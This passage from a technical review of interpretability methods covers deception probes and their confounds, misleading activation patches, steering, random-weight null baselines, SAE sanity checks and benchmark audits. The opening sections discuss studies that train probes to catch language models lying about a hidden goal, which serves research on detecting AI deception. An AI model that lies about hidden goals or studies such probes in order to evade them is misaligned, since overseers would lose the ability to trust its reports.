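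*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) applied much of this on a large scale. Its dataset has 163,016 transcripts, most of which end with a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" The first answer can be honest or deceptive, and so can the reply. "Yes" is true after an honest answer but a lie after a deceptive one, so a probe can't succeed by learning the word. The researchers also balanced the number of true and false examples and controlled for transcript length and the number of messages.

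In one test, two models denied having the same hidden goal, but only one was lying. A probe trained on the dataset separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995, although nothing in the text distinguished them. The two models had different training, so some other difference between their activations could in principle have helped. But with a threshold chosen on other data, the probe flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. An unrelated difference would produce that result only if it shifted the probe's scores in the right direction and by about the right amount.

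Results on the original dataset are a poor guide to which probe will transfer. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on trivia questions and applied them unchanged to two other datasets. On Qwen 2.5 3B, a non-linear probe had an AUROC of 0.79 on the trivia questions but 0.57 on one of the new datasets. The simplest probe had an AUROC of 0.54 on the trivia questions but 0.67 on both new datasets.

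#### Confounds nobody thought of

A crossed design protects only against the confounds that researchers include in it. Von Klinski and colleagues found that on Gemma 4 31B, the probe based on "Did you lie?" was almost perfect on all three confound tests (likelihood, a character's belief and formatting compliance) but scored 0.171 on role-play with a shared prompt. Something else must have misled the probe, and they don't know what. They expect many more confounds, including some that could break their own probe.

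Crossing the concept with every possible confound soon becomes impractical, since a concept and ten confounds, each with two values, have 2,048 combinations. Researchers only need enough variety that no confound predicts the label, but they can't check this for a property they haven't thought to record. Testing on new data from people who had no part in building the training set offers some protection, because those examples are less likely to share its accidental patterns.

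Training a deception probe on both honest and deceptive cases requires lies that someone has already identified. The most useful examples would come from the model being audited, but Jayabahu notes that an auditor may have none if nobody has caught that model lying. Researchers can instead use instructed lies, games and specially trained models, but a probe trained on these may miss the model's own undiscovered lies if it relies on confounds that the substitutes share and the real lies lack.

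## How intervening on a direction can mislead

Intervening seems to avoid the confounds that make probe results misleading. If a researcher changes only one direction in the activation vector and the output changes, the intervention must have caused the difference. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas that language models adopt, states the common view that statistics about a feature can only find correlates, while steering shows causal relationships.

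A researcher may change a model's behaviour by intervening on a direction. But the model may never make the same change itself, in which case the direction plays no part in its ordinary behaviour.

### Patching along one direction

Activation patching can replace as little as one direction of an activation vector. Let $h_B$ be the vector on the input that the researcher wants to change, $h_A$ the vector on another input, and $v$ a direction of length one. The patched vector is

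$$h_B' = h_B + (v\cdot h_A - v\cdot h_B)\,v$$

The patched activation has the other input's value along $v$ and keeps its own values in every direction perpendicular to $v$. If the model stores a property along $v$, it should behave as if that property had changed. Researchers often find $v$ by training. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the best-known method, adjusts $v$ until patching along it has the intended effect on the output.

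Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can work for the wrong reason. Their simplest example is a network that takes a number $x$, computes three hidden units and returns $x$:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0\,h_1 + 2\,h_2 + 1\,h_3 = x$$

The first unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second has a strong connection to the output but is always zero, so it is called dormant. The third carries the signal from the input to the output.

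Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in values from a run on 5:

| Direction patched | Hidden units after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| first unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| sum of the first and second | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

For the last row, $v = (1,1,0)/\sqrt2$. The two runs have values of $5/\sqrt2$ and $1/\sqrt2$ along $v$, so the patch adds $(4/\sqrt2)\,v = (2, 2, 0)$. The output is then $2\times2 + 1 = 5$. The difference between the inputs comes from the first unit. The patch writes half of that difference into the second unit, whose weight of 2 doubles it back to the full amount.

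This direction is as good as the third unit only if we judge by the output alone. No input gives the second unit a value of 2, and the third unit still holds the old signal.

The example depends on treating the three units as the network's real parts. Makelov and colleagues show that describing the hidden layer in rotated coordinates makes the misleading direction the one that carries the signal. They argue that this description is less plausible in a real language model, because the rotation would have to mix the activations of different components.

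### The same pattern in GPT-2

The main experiment used GPT-2 and sentences like "Anna and Tom went to the shop. Tom gave a drink to", which should end in "Anna". Earlier research had found attention heads in layers 7 and 8 that signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in layers 9 to 11 that use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP block in layer 8 is between the two groups and seemed to contribute little.

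The researchers used DAS to look for the signal both among the hidden units of that MLP block and in the vector that layer 8 passes on. They measured the logit difference, the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. A fall of more than 100% means the model now scores the wrong name higher on average.

Patching along the direction in the MLP block cut the logit difference by 46.7%, but patching the whole block slightly increased it. If the block carried the signal, we would expect the two patches to have similar effects.

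To find out why, they split the direction into two parts. The block has 3,072 hidden units but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden space can't affect anything later. One part of the direction lies in those dimensions, and the other affects the output. They similarly split the direction in the vector between layers, based on what three of the later attention heads read.

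| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| MLP block: trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP block: only the part that reaches the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP block: only the part that doesn't | 0% | 0.0% |
| MLP block: everything | −8% | 0.0% |
| Vector between layers: trained direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Vector between layers: only the part the heads read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
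| Vector between layers: only the part they don't | 13.9% | 0.4% |
| Vector between layers: everything | 123.6% | 54.8% |

In the MLP block, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that has no effect by itself, as in the toy network. In the vector between layers, most of the effect remained without the unread part. The direction in that vector also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most affects the later heads' attention, which is good evidence that the model uses it.

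A further test makes it unlikely that the MLP block holds the signal in some hidden form. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in a copy of the block with random weights, then added the effect of patching that direction to the real block's output. This reduced the logit difference even more than patching the original direction had. A block with random weights has learned nothing about names, so finding a direction that works in the real block is not evidence that the real block has learned anything about them. The researchers expect to find such directions in most unused MLP blocks that lie between two communicating components.

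They found the same pattern with facts, where a patch could change the model's answer about the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. They also showed that in many layers, a popular method for editing facts has nearly the same effect as such a patch. This could explain why editing a fact sometimes works in a layer that doesn't seem to store it.

### Whether the effect is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* and argue that a good explanation can fail the split test. The third unit of the toy network, $(0,0,1)$, splits into $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, which reaches the output, and $(0,-0.4,0.8)$, which doesn't. Patching along the first part moves the result from 1 to only 1.8, instead of 5, so the real signal seems to fail the test.

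This calculation leaves that part at a length of 0.45, while the patching formula assumes a length of one. When it is rescaled to length one, the output is 5 and the third unit passes. (Wu and colleagues mistakenly say in a footnote that rescaling would make the failure worse.) But the misleading direction then passes too, because the toy network has only one output and the parts of the two directions that reach it differ only in length. The split test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this network. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the block writes 768 numbers.

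Their broader argument, which doesn't depend on this arithmetic, is that activations vary with the input in many directions, and there is no reason to expect this variation to be limited to directions that affect later components. A large part of a genuine signal can therefore fail to reach the output.

Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak. The patch in the MLP block changed only 4.2% of answers on a task that the model gets right about 92% of the time, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually contribute to one signal, so a component that moves the model's preference almost halfway is important even if it rarely changes the answer. The criticism of the experiment on facts is stronger, because each direction was trained on a single pair of facts and may reveal little about how the model recalls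 facts in general.

Both groups expect such directions to be common, and much of their disagreement is about what an explanation is for. Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported case as evidence of latent causal structure, which is reasonable if the goal is to learn what interventions could make a model do. But the random-weights test supports the view of Makelov and colleagues for an auditor who wants to know how the model produces its ordinary answers.

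### Training a direction for a large effect

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proposes measuring how much of an effect the model itself produces by comparing patching along a trained direction with patching the whole vector at the same place, which needs no training.

Let $\Delta = h_A - h_B$ be the difference between the two runs, and let $w$ be the gradient of the output, which measures its sensitivity to each direction. For small changes,

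$$\text{effect of patching along } d \approx (w\cdot d)(d\cdot\Delta), \qquad \text{effect of patching everything} \approx w\cdot\Delta$$

If a set of directions at right angles fills the whole space, their separate effects add up to the effect of patching everything. One direction can therefore exceed the whole only if the others together push the output back. The largest possible effect for a single direction is

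$$\tfrac12\big(w\cdot\Delta + \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert\big)$$

and the best direction lies halfway between $w$ and $\Delta$.

These formulas are exact for the toy network, where $w = (0,2,1)$ and $\Delta = (4,0,4)$. Patching all three units raises the output by 4, from 1 to 5. Patching the single direction with the largest effect raises it by 8.3, to 9.3, about twice as much as changing the input does. A method that maximizes the effect would therefore choose this direction over both the third unit and the misleading direction.

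DAS often uses a cross-entropy loss, which keeps rewarding a higher probability for the intended answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained it this way on 14 language models, starting with the last vector before the output, where patching the whole vector has the same effect as swapping the input. Patching only the trained direction had a larger effect than swapping the input in 1,103 of 1,168 cases. The median effect was 1.6 to 3.0 times as large, depending on the model. This excess came mostly from the training objective, since changing only the loss to target the effect of swapping the input brought the median within 3% of that target.

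The trained directions also had inflated effects earlier in the network, at 16,489 of 18,221 places tested in six small models. At 4,300 places, the direction changed the output even though patching the whole vector had no significant positive effect, alone or in combination with another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of swapping the input. Holding the attention weights at their original values removed 58% of the excess effect, so some of these directions probably work by increasing attention to a token that would otherwise receive little.

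Directions calculated by subtracting one group's average activations from another's, without training on the output, had a combined effect 0.88 times that of patching the whole vector. Such directions seem less prone to inflation, at least when used for patching.

An inflated effect doesn't prove that a direction is wrong. In the GPT-2 experiment, the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine also had a larger effect than the whole vector (140.7% versus 123.6%). Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting both effects and not counting the excess as stronger evidence. If patching the whole vector has no effect, they advise against using the trained direction's effect as evidence that the model uses that location. Their comparison can miss a signal that the model spreads over three or more parts of a sentence. The rule that separate effects add up doesn't apply to an SAE's overlapping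 directions, but researchers can still compare a feature's effect with the whole vector's.

### What steering shows

Patching at least uses a value from a real input, while a researcher who steers can add any amount of a direction. 

*Qwen-Scope* (2026), which describes SAE tools for the Qwen models, explains that this method relies on the hypothesis that models encode concepts, skills and behaviours as directions. If so, moving along a direction should move the computation towards the concept it represents.

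Successful steering doesn't confirm that the model uses the direction. In the toy network, adding 2 to the dormant unit raises the output by 4 on every input, although the network never uses that unit. Ablation gives the right answer here, because setting the unit to zero changes nothing. It can mislead in other cases, because other components sometimes compensate for a removed one. Likewise, the gains from steering reasoning features don't confirm that the model uses those features.

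An intervention can also mislead because of its size. *Many Are My Names* adds or subtracts twice a feature's highest activation in its text collection, at every token. A model may respond differently to a change this large than to the feature's ordinary activity.

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes how researchers still use steering to check feature labels, and warns that at some strengths the output may not change as the feature's label and activity suggest. The strength needed also depends partly on the dictionary. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that the number and closeness of a feature's neighbours help predict the strength needed for a fixed effect, with rank correlations of up to 0.55 in absolute value. Since retraining an SAE can change those neighbours, a weak steering effect is poor evidence that the model lacks the concept.

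Evidence from inputs and interventions sometimes agrees. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026), researchers edited images in ways that should make a car stop and found the SAE features that responded most. Amplifying those features also tended to change the braking as expected. This is better evidence than either test alone, because the researchers measured the features' response to the images separately from their effect on braking. To show that the edited images cause braking through these features, they could hold the features at their original values while showing the edited images, and check whether the car still brakes.

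### What a feature detects and what it does

A feature can have a correct label and affect the model's output, yet still not have a consistent effect across contexts. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* tested this on three SAEs trained on one layer of Gemma-2-2B. The researchers removed each feature in up to 64 contexts where it was active and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. If a feature had a consistent effect, these changes would point in the same direction every time.

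They compared features linked to a fact (the country a city is in) with features active throughout tasks such as copying a word or applying a rule from the prompt.

| Features | Number analysed | Effects in one consistent direction |
|---|---|---|
| City's country, ReLU SAE | 7,715 | 5 |
| City's country, TopK SAE | 1,167 | 14 |
| City's country, Matryoshka SAE | 1,750 | 6 |
| Prompt-based tasks, all three SAEs | 239 | 3 |

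Removing nine of the features for prompt-based tasks from the TopK SAE's code reduced accuracy on a word-classification task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine random features with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. The task features' varied effects make sense if they help perform an operation rather than produce a particular answer. For example, a feature that helps copy a word should favour "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another.

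Consistent effects were rare partly because the test is demanding. It compares changes across the whole vocabulary, so a feature could reliably raise the score of "France" and still fail because its other effects vary. For 14–36% of the country features, depending on the SAE, the effects did show some simpler structure, usually spread over several directions. Many of the rest fitted none of the patterns the researchers tested.

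The paper also cites Arad and colleagues (2025), who distinguish input features, which mainly capture patterns in the text, from output features, which have an understandable effect on what the model writes. Automated labels usually describe only the input side, so anyone who plans to steer with a feature needs a second description, based on what happens when they change it in many different prompts.

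## Testing explanations against random baselines

Makelov and colleagues found a direction in GPT-2's MLP block, then looked for one in a copy of the block with random weights. The direction from the random copy worked even better. In a null baseline like this one, researchers run the same analysis on something that cannot contain the structure they claim to have found. A high score supports an explanation only if it is clearly higher than the null baseline's.

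*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a well-known null baseline in neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran an analysis that was standard at the time. The analysis identified parts of the salmon's brain as predictive of the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many locations without correcting for how many would pass by chance.

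### Language models with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. They had a language model label 100 features from each SAE. To score a label, they highlighted tokens in a set of passages and asked a language model whether those were the tokens the feature fired on.

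In the largest model, the label scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. In the smallest, the random versions scored lower. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose label scores distinguished trained from random one-layer models.

In a further control, Heap and colleagues took the trained model and gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared. Label scores fell almost to chance, which shows that they still measure something. A random network represents each word fairly consistently, so one of its features can fire on every "Tuesday", and "the word Tuesday" would be an accurate label. The label's accuracy would not show that the network had learned a concept.

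The trained and random models did differ in how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of the trained models but stayed low in the random ones. However, a wide spread is not enough to show that a feature is abstract, because the spread was also consistently high in the control with changing token vectors.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* found that seed stability also distinguished trained from random networks. On ordinary GPT-2, many features were stable, meaning that they recurred in SAEs trained with different seeds. On a randomly initialised GPT-2, far fewer were stable and most were unstable across a wide range of matching thresholds, although label scores could still be high.

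The study doesn't explain why the random network's features were so unstable. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens and the SAEs had only 16,384 features, so each run may have covered different tokens or grouped them differently. If so, an SAE with more features than tokens might be fairly stable even on a random network. The control used one architecture, and repeating it with larger SAEs would show how far the result extends.

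### SAEs with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested whether good reconstruction means that an SAE has found the right features. They then kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE instead.

One experiment used synthetic data in 100 dimensions, generated from 3,200 ground-truth features with about 20 active at a time. The SAEs were trained with the correct dictionary size and L0. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the ground-truth features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the other three recovered almost none, with BatchTopK finding 3 of the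 3,200.

This is clear evidence that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well with the wrong features. The recovery rates are probably weaker evidence about real models, because the test has unusually many active features for its number of dimensions. It has 20 active features in 100 dimensions, a ratio of 20%, compared with 7% for an SAE on Gemma-2-2B with 160 active features. BatchTopK did far better in Tang and colleagues' benchmark, where the ratio is lower.

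For the real model, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 features on Gemma-2-2B, along with three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** the directions stay at their random starting values, and the encoder learns as usual.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder weights stay random, so training can change only the thresholds for firing and the decoder.

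The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active features. The probing columns show how accurately a classifier identifies concepts such as sentiment or language from the one or five most relevant features. Guessing would give 0.5. The editing test uses features to change one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there. Its score is the average of the two success rates.

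| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Label scores averaged 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. With a frozen encoder, roughly 30% of features scored above 0.7.

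Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs, so good scores are not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. But no single baseline comes close on every measure. The headline comparison uses the best baseline for each one, which is the frozen decoder for probing and the soft-frozen decoder for labels and editing.

The frozen decoder's editing score of 0.554 is also weaker than it looks, because an edit that changes nothing scores 0.5. Such an edit fails completely on the target fact and succeeds completely on the others. In the two other layers tested, one in Gemma and one in Llama-3-8B, every SAE scored between 0.48 and 0.54, including the fully trained ones, so the test had little chance of distinguishing between them.

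Across the three layers, the fully trained SAEs did significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on single-feature probing, and 20 of 30 on editing. Each comparison used only three seeds, so a difference that was not significant may still be real.

#### What the baselines can still learn

The soft-frozen decoder is less random than its name suggests. Suppose a feature starts at a random direction $r$, and a concept's direction $c$ is at right angles to it, as is nearly true of most pairs of directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. Training can move the feature to

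$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,c$$

which keeps the required similarity of 0.8 with its start and has a similarity of 0.6 with the concept. The closest of 73,728 random directions would typically have a similarity of only about 0.1. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a concept has almost no chance of lying within 0.8 of any random start. That is correct, but a feature can be useful without being so close. Even when they raised the limit to 0.95, a feature could still reach a similarity of 0.31 with a concept.

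With a frozen decoder, the encoder can still learn when each feature should fire, and label scores and probing depend only on that. The frozen encoder is a better baseline for those tests, and its label scores were clearly lower. It still reflects some learned structure, because its inputs are activations from a trained language model. The BERT study found that texts far along an arbitrary direction in such a model can have something in common.

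Korznikov and colleagues also suspect that ordinary SAEs stay close to their random starts. In one run, explained variance had reached 0.80 after 5% of training, when most directions had barely moved, and it ended at 0.86. But agreement between seeds suggests that many features in finished SAEs do move far from their starts. If two directions with unrelated starts move towards the same concept, each needs a similarity of at least 0.84 with that concept for their similarity with each other to reach 0.7. Each can then have a similarity of at most 0.55 with its own start. Paulo and Belrose found matches with a similarity of at least 0.7 for 42% of features on Pythia-160M, so those features had probably moved well beyond the soft-frozen limit. The argument doesn't cover features without a match.

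The researchers describe their result as a criticism of how the field evaluates SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new type of SAE and comparing them on each measure. Comparing decoders across seeds as well would identify a frozen one, because its directions are unrelated from one seed to the next.

### A significance test with random networks

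How far above the null baseline a score needs to be depends on how much the baseline itself varies. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this into a hypothesis test:

1. Choose a number that measures how well the explanation works, such as a probe's accuracy or a circuit's faithfulness, and calculate it for the real network. Call it $T_{\text{obs}}$.
2. Build $B$ null networks, for instance by giving the same architecture new random weights each time.
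3. Repeat the entire analysis on each null network, including any training or search, to get $T_1, \dots, T_B$.
4. Count how many null results are at least as high as the real one, and calculate

$$\hat p = \frac{1+\#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

If 3 of 100 null networks match or exceed the real network's score, $\hat p$ is 4/101, or about 0.04. The smallest possible value is $1/(B+1)$, so a result below 0.05 requires at least 20 null networks. Repeating the whole analysis on each null network matters because a flexible method can find apparent structure in almost any network. A probe trained on the real network and then applied to random ones would fail because it was fitted to different activations, even if a probe trained on the random networks could succeed.

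The paper tries this on probes that predict whether a film review is positive. Probes on every layer of BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomly initialised copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random copies.

The test measures what training adds, so these results don't mean that BERT lacks the information. Many words reveal their part of speech or a reviewer's opinion by themselves, and a random network passes much of that information on.

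In a third experiment, the researchers kept the token vectors of Pythia-160M and randomised only the layers after them. A probe could predict the location of places from the token vectors alone, with an $R^2$ (the share of variation it explains) of about 0.45. This fell to about 0.38 by the last random layer. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones, so training had added or preserved some spatial information. Without the random layers for comparison, the researchers couldn't have separated this effect of training from what the token vectors already held.

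Two different circuits can both outperform every random network, so passing the test does not show that an explanation is unique. A feature with a confounded label can also pass.

### Testing thousands of features at once

The false-positive problem in the dead salmon fMRI study also arises when researchers search an SAE for features related to a concept. If none of 32,768 features were related to it, about 1,600 would pass a test at the usual 5% level by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this with knockoffs, a statistical method that gives each feature its own null baseline.

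A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature. It has the same correlations with the other features as the original does, but researchers generate it without looking at the labels, so it can't add any information about them. They then train one classifier on the originals and copies together and compare the weight each receives:

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

Here $\beta_j$ is the weight on feature $j$ and $\tilde\beta_j$ the weight on its copy. For a feature that adds nothing, $W_j$ is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of strongly negative scores therefore estimates how many strongly positive ones are flukes. The method selects every feature with $W_j \ge t$, where $t$ is the smallest threshold for which

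$$\frac{1+\#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

and $q$ is the false discovery rate, the average share of selected features that the researcher is willing to get wrong.

Enkhbayar applied this method to an SAE on Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled as positive or negative. With $q = 0.1$, the method selected 129 of 512 features at a threshold of 0.158. The formula implies that at most 11 features scored −0.158 or lower.

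The guarantee requires the copies to follow the same joint distribution as the originals. Enkhbayar generated them from a Gaussian distribution, but SAE feature strengths are never negative and often exactly zero, so the true error rate could be above 10%. Enkhbayar also excluded rare features, keeping only the 512 most active of the 32,768 to have enough data to estimate the correlations.

Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% of the tested features are noise or spurious correlations, but the method doesn't show this. A feature can fail the test because there was too little data, because another feature carries the same information, or because it represents something other than sentiment. A feature that passes can still have the wrong label, for instance if it responds only to the word "excellent".

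### A null baseline that is too easy to beat

The simplest null baseline keeps the network and shuffles the labels. Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) show in *PHYSSAE* how this baseline can make almost any result look significant. They studied small networks that take a point in space and time as input and solve physics equations. They looked for SAE features that track physical quantities, such as how steeply a shock wave rises.

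Every real correlation was more than five standard deviations above the correlations obtained after shuffling each quantity's values among the points. But physical quantities usually change smoothly from one point to the next, and so do the activations of almost any network, trained or not. Two smooth patterns can easily correlate by chance. Shuffling removes the smoothness from the physical quantities, so the comparison shows only that a smooth pattern matches the activations better than a shuffled one.

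Patil and colleagues used five untrained networks and 15 networks trained on other equations as baselines, and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the baseline scores. The best SAE feature exceeded this threshold for only 13 of 25 quantities, and a probe on the whole layer exceeded it for 16.

The stricter baseline can be too hard to beat. For an equation describing the spread of heat, no SAE feature passed for any of the three quantities, although the network solved the equation with an error of 0.1%. The solution is a smooth hump that any network can represent, so training could make little visible difference.

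Results that did pass were much more informative. Each equation is a sum of terms, and the researchers predicted that a network would represent the separate terms of the equation it was trained on. They fixed five predictions and the scoring rules before training networks on three new equations, and all five held. In one case, a probe recovered a term with an $R^2$ of 0.99, compared with 0.15 at the 95th percentile of the null networks. One of the five predictions was that a very simple quantity, the size of the solution, would not beat the baseline by the required margin, which helps show that the test was not too lenient.

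Text can cause the same problem as smooth physical quantities. Suppose a researcher labels 100 documents by topic and tests a feature on every token. Tokens in the same document share a topic, and a feature might fire throughout a few documents because of their layout. Shuffling the labels token by token would break up the long runs of identical labels and make an accidental correlation look significant. Shuffling the labels between whole documents would be a fairer test.

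The choice of baseline therefore depends on the claim:

| What researchers randomise | What a better real score suggests |
|---|---|
| The labels | The activations predict the concept better than chance. |
| All the network's weights | Training added something to what the input and architecture provide. |
| All weights except the token vectors | The trained layers added something to the token vectors. |
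| The task the network learned | The result is specific to the original task. |
| Part of the SAE | Training that part of the SAE improved the score. |

### Testing the benchmarks

If a score measures the wrong thing, comparing it with a null baseline won't fix that. Researchers usually use a set of tests called SAEBench to compare SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of these tests. It repeated each one on the same SAE with different random seeds, tracked the scores as SAEs trained, and, where possible, compared the scores with the ground truth on synthetic data.

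Repeating a test shows how large a difference between two SAEs must be to exceed the random variation between runs. The table gives this threshold for comparing two single runs, based on a public SAE for Gemma-2-2B.

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing with five features, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Label scores | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Probing with one feature, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
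| Spurious correlation removal, 10 features | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 500 features | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Korznikov and colleagues used the five-dataset version of single-feature probing. They found a gap of 0.029 between a fully trained SAE and one with a frozen decoder, smaller than the 0.035 in the table. Averaging over three seeds helps, but the larger set of 113 datasets would better test whether the two SAEs perform alike.

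#### The failure of the spurious-correlation test

Spurious correlation removal is meant to measure whether an SAE separates two concepts that occur together. Researchers train a probe to recognise a profession from biographies in which, for example, all the doctors are men, so the probe also learns to rely on gender. They then zero the SAE features most closely linked to gender and test the probe on balanced data. As *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) explains, a score of 1 means zeroing them recovers all the accuracy lost to the spurious correlation, and 0 means it recovers none.

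Chanin trained 35 SAEs on synthetic data with known features and added a perfect SAE that used the true feature directions and returned the exact feature strengths. With 10 features removed, the perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of the trained ones. Removing more features made the test worse. The rank correlation between an SAE's score and how well its directions matched the truth fell from +0.65 with 10 features removed to −0.15 with 100 and −0.64 with 500, where better SAEs tended to get worse scores.

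One possible reason is that a perfect SAE needs only one feature for the spurious concept. The test would then also remove at least nine other features, some of which might help the probe detect the intended concept.

The test also failed on Gemma-2-2B. With 500 features removed, scores fell as SAEs trained, which would mean training makes an SAE worse. With 10 features removed, scores fell for two of the four SAEs. Targeted probe perturbation checks whether removing the features most important to one probe leaves other probes unharmed. It had similar problems, and on synthetic data with 10 features removed, its correlation with the truth was close to zero. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both tests.

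This casts doubt on two earlier comparisons that used tests of this kind. In one, Nelson and colleagues' AbsTopK SAEs scored lower. In the other, giving more weight to a Matryoshka SAE's inner groups produced unexplained gains.

Probing did better. On synthetic concepts that the SAEs could represent at least in part, its scores correlated with how well the SAEs matched the truth, with coefficients between +0.48 and +0.87. But with only 16 features, accuracy on single concepts was already above 0.99 for almost every trained SAE, although their average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

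None of the tests separated similar SAEs well. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each, and only seven of 34 measures showed a difference between variants that was clearly larger than chance. Four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several other measures, a different variant scored best with each seed.

The audit's synthetic data may not resemble real activations, and changing how Chanin generated the data lowered the correlation between the spurious-correlation test and the truth from +0.90 to −0.10. He also could not compare label scores or editing with a known truth, because they need real text or a real language model.

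### Which test catches which error

Each of these tests, like the earlier ones, can expose some errors and miss others.

| Error | Test that can expose it | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate label is taken as evidence of a learned concept | Repeat the analysis on networks with random weights | Wrong labels for features that training did produce |
| A feature appears in only one training run | Retrain the SAE with other seeds and compare both directions and firing | Errors that every run makes |
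| A feature mixes concepts or has gaps | Change the dictionary size or L0, and check the feature on labelled examples | Concepts for which nobody has reliable labels |
| A label is too broad | Collect examples of the concept without using the feature | Kinds of example nobody collected |
| A feature responds to particular words | Insert the words into unrelated text, and paraphrase the original | Broader patterns that the paraphrases keep |
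| A probe responds to format or instructions | Vary the concept and the suspected confound separately | Confounds nobody thought of |
| A feature matches a concept by chance | Use knockoffs or another correction for multiple tests | Confounds, and features too rare to test |
| A patched direction works through a route the model doesn't use | Patch the whole vector, and try a component with random weights | Signals spread over several places |
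| A circuit is one of several that work | Repeat the search on new prompts, and remove the circuit from the model | Routes that only untested prompts use |
| A benchmark rewards worse SAEs | Score a perfect SAE on synthetic data | Differences between synthetic and real activations |
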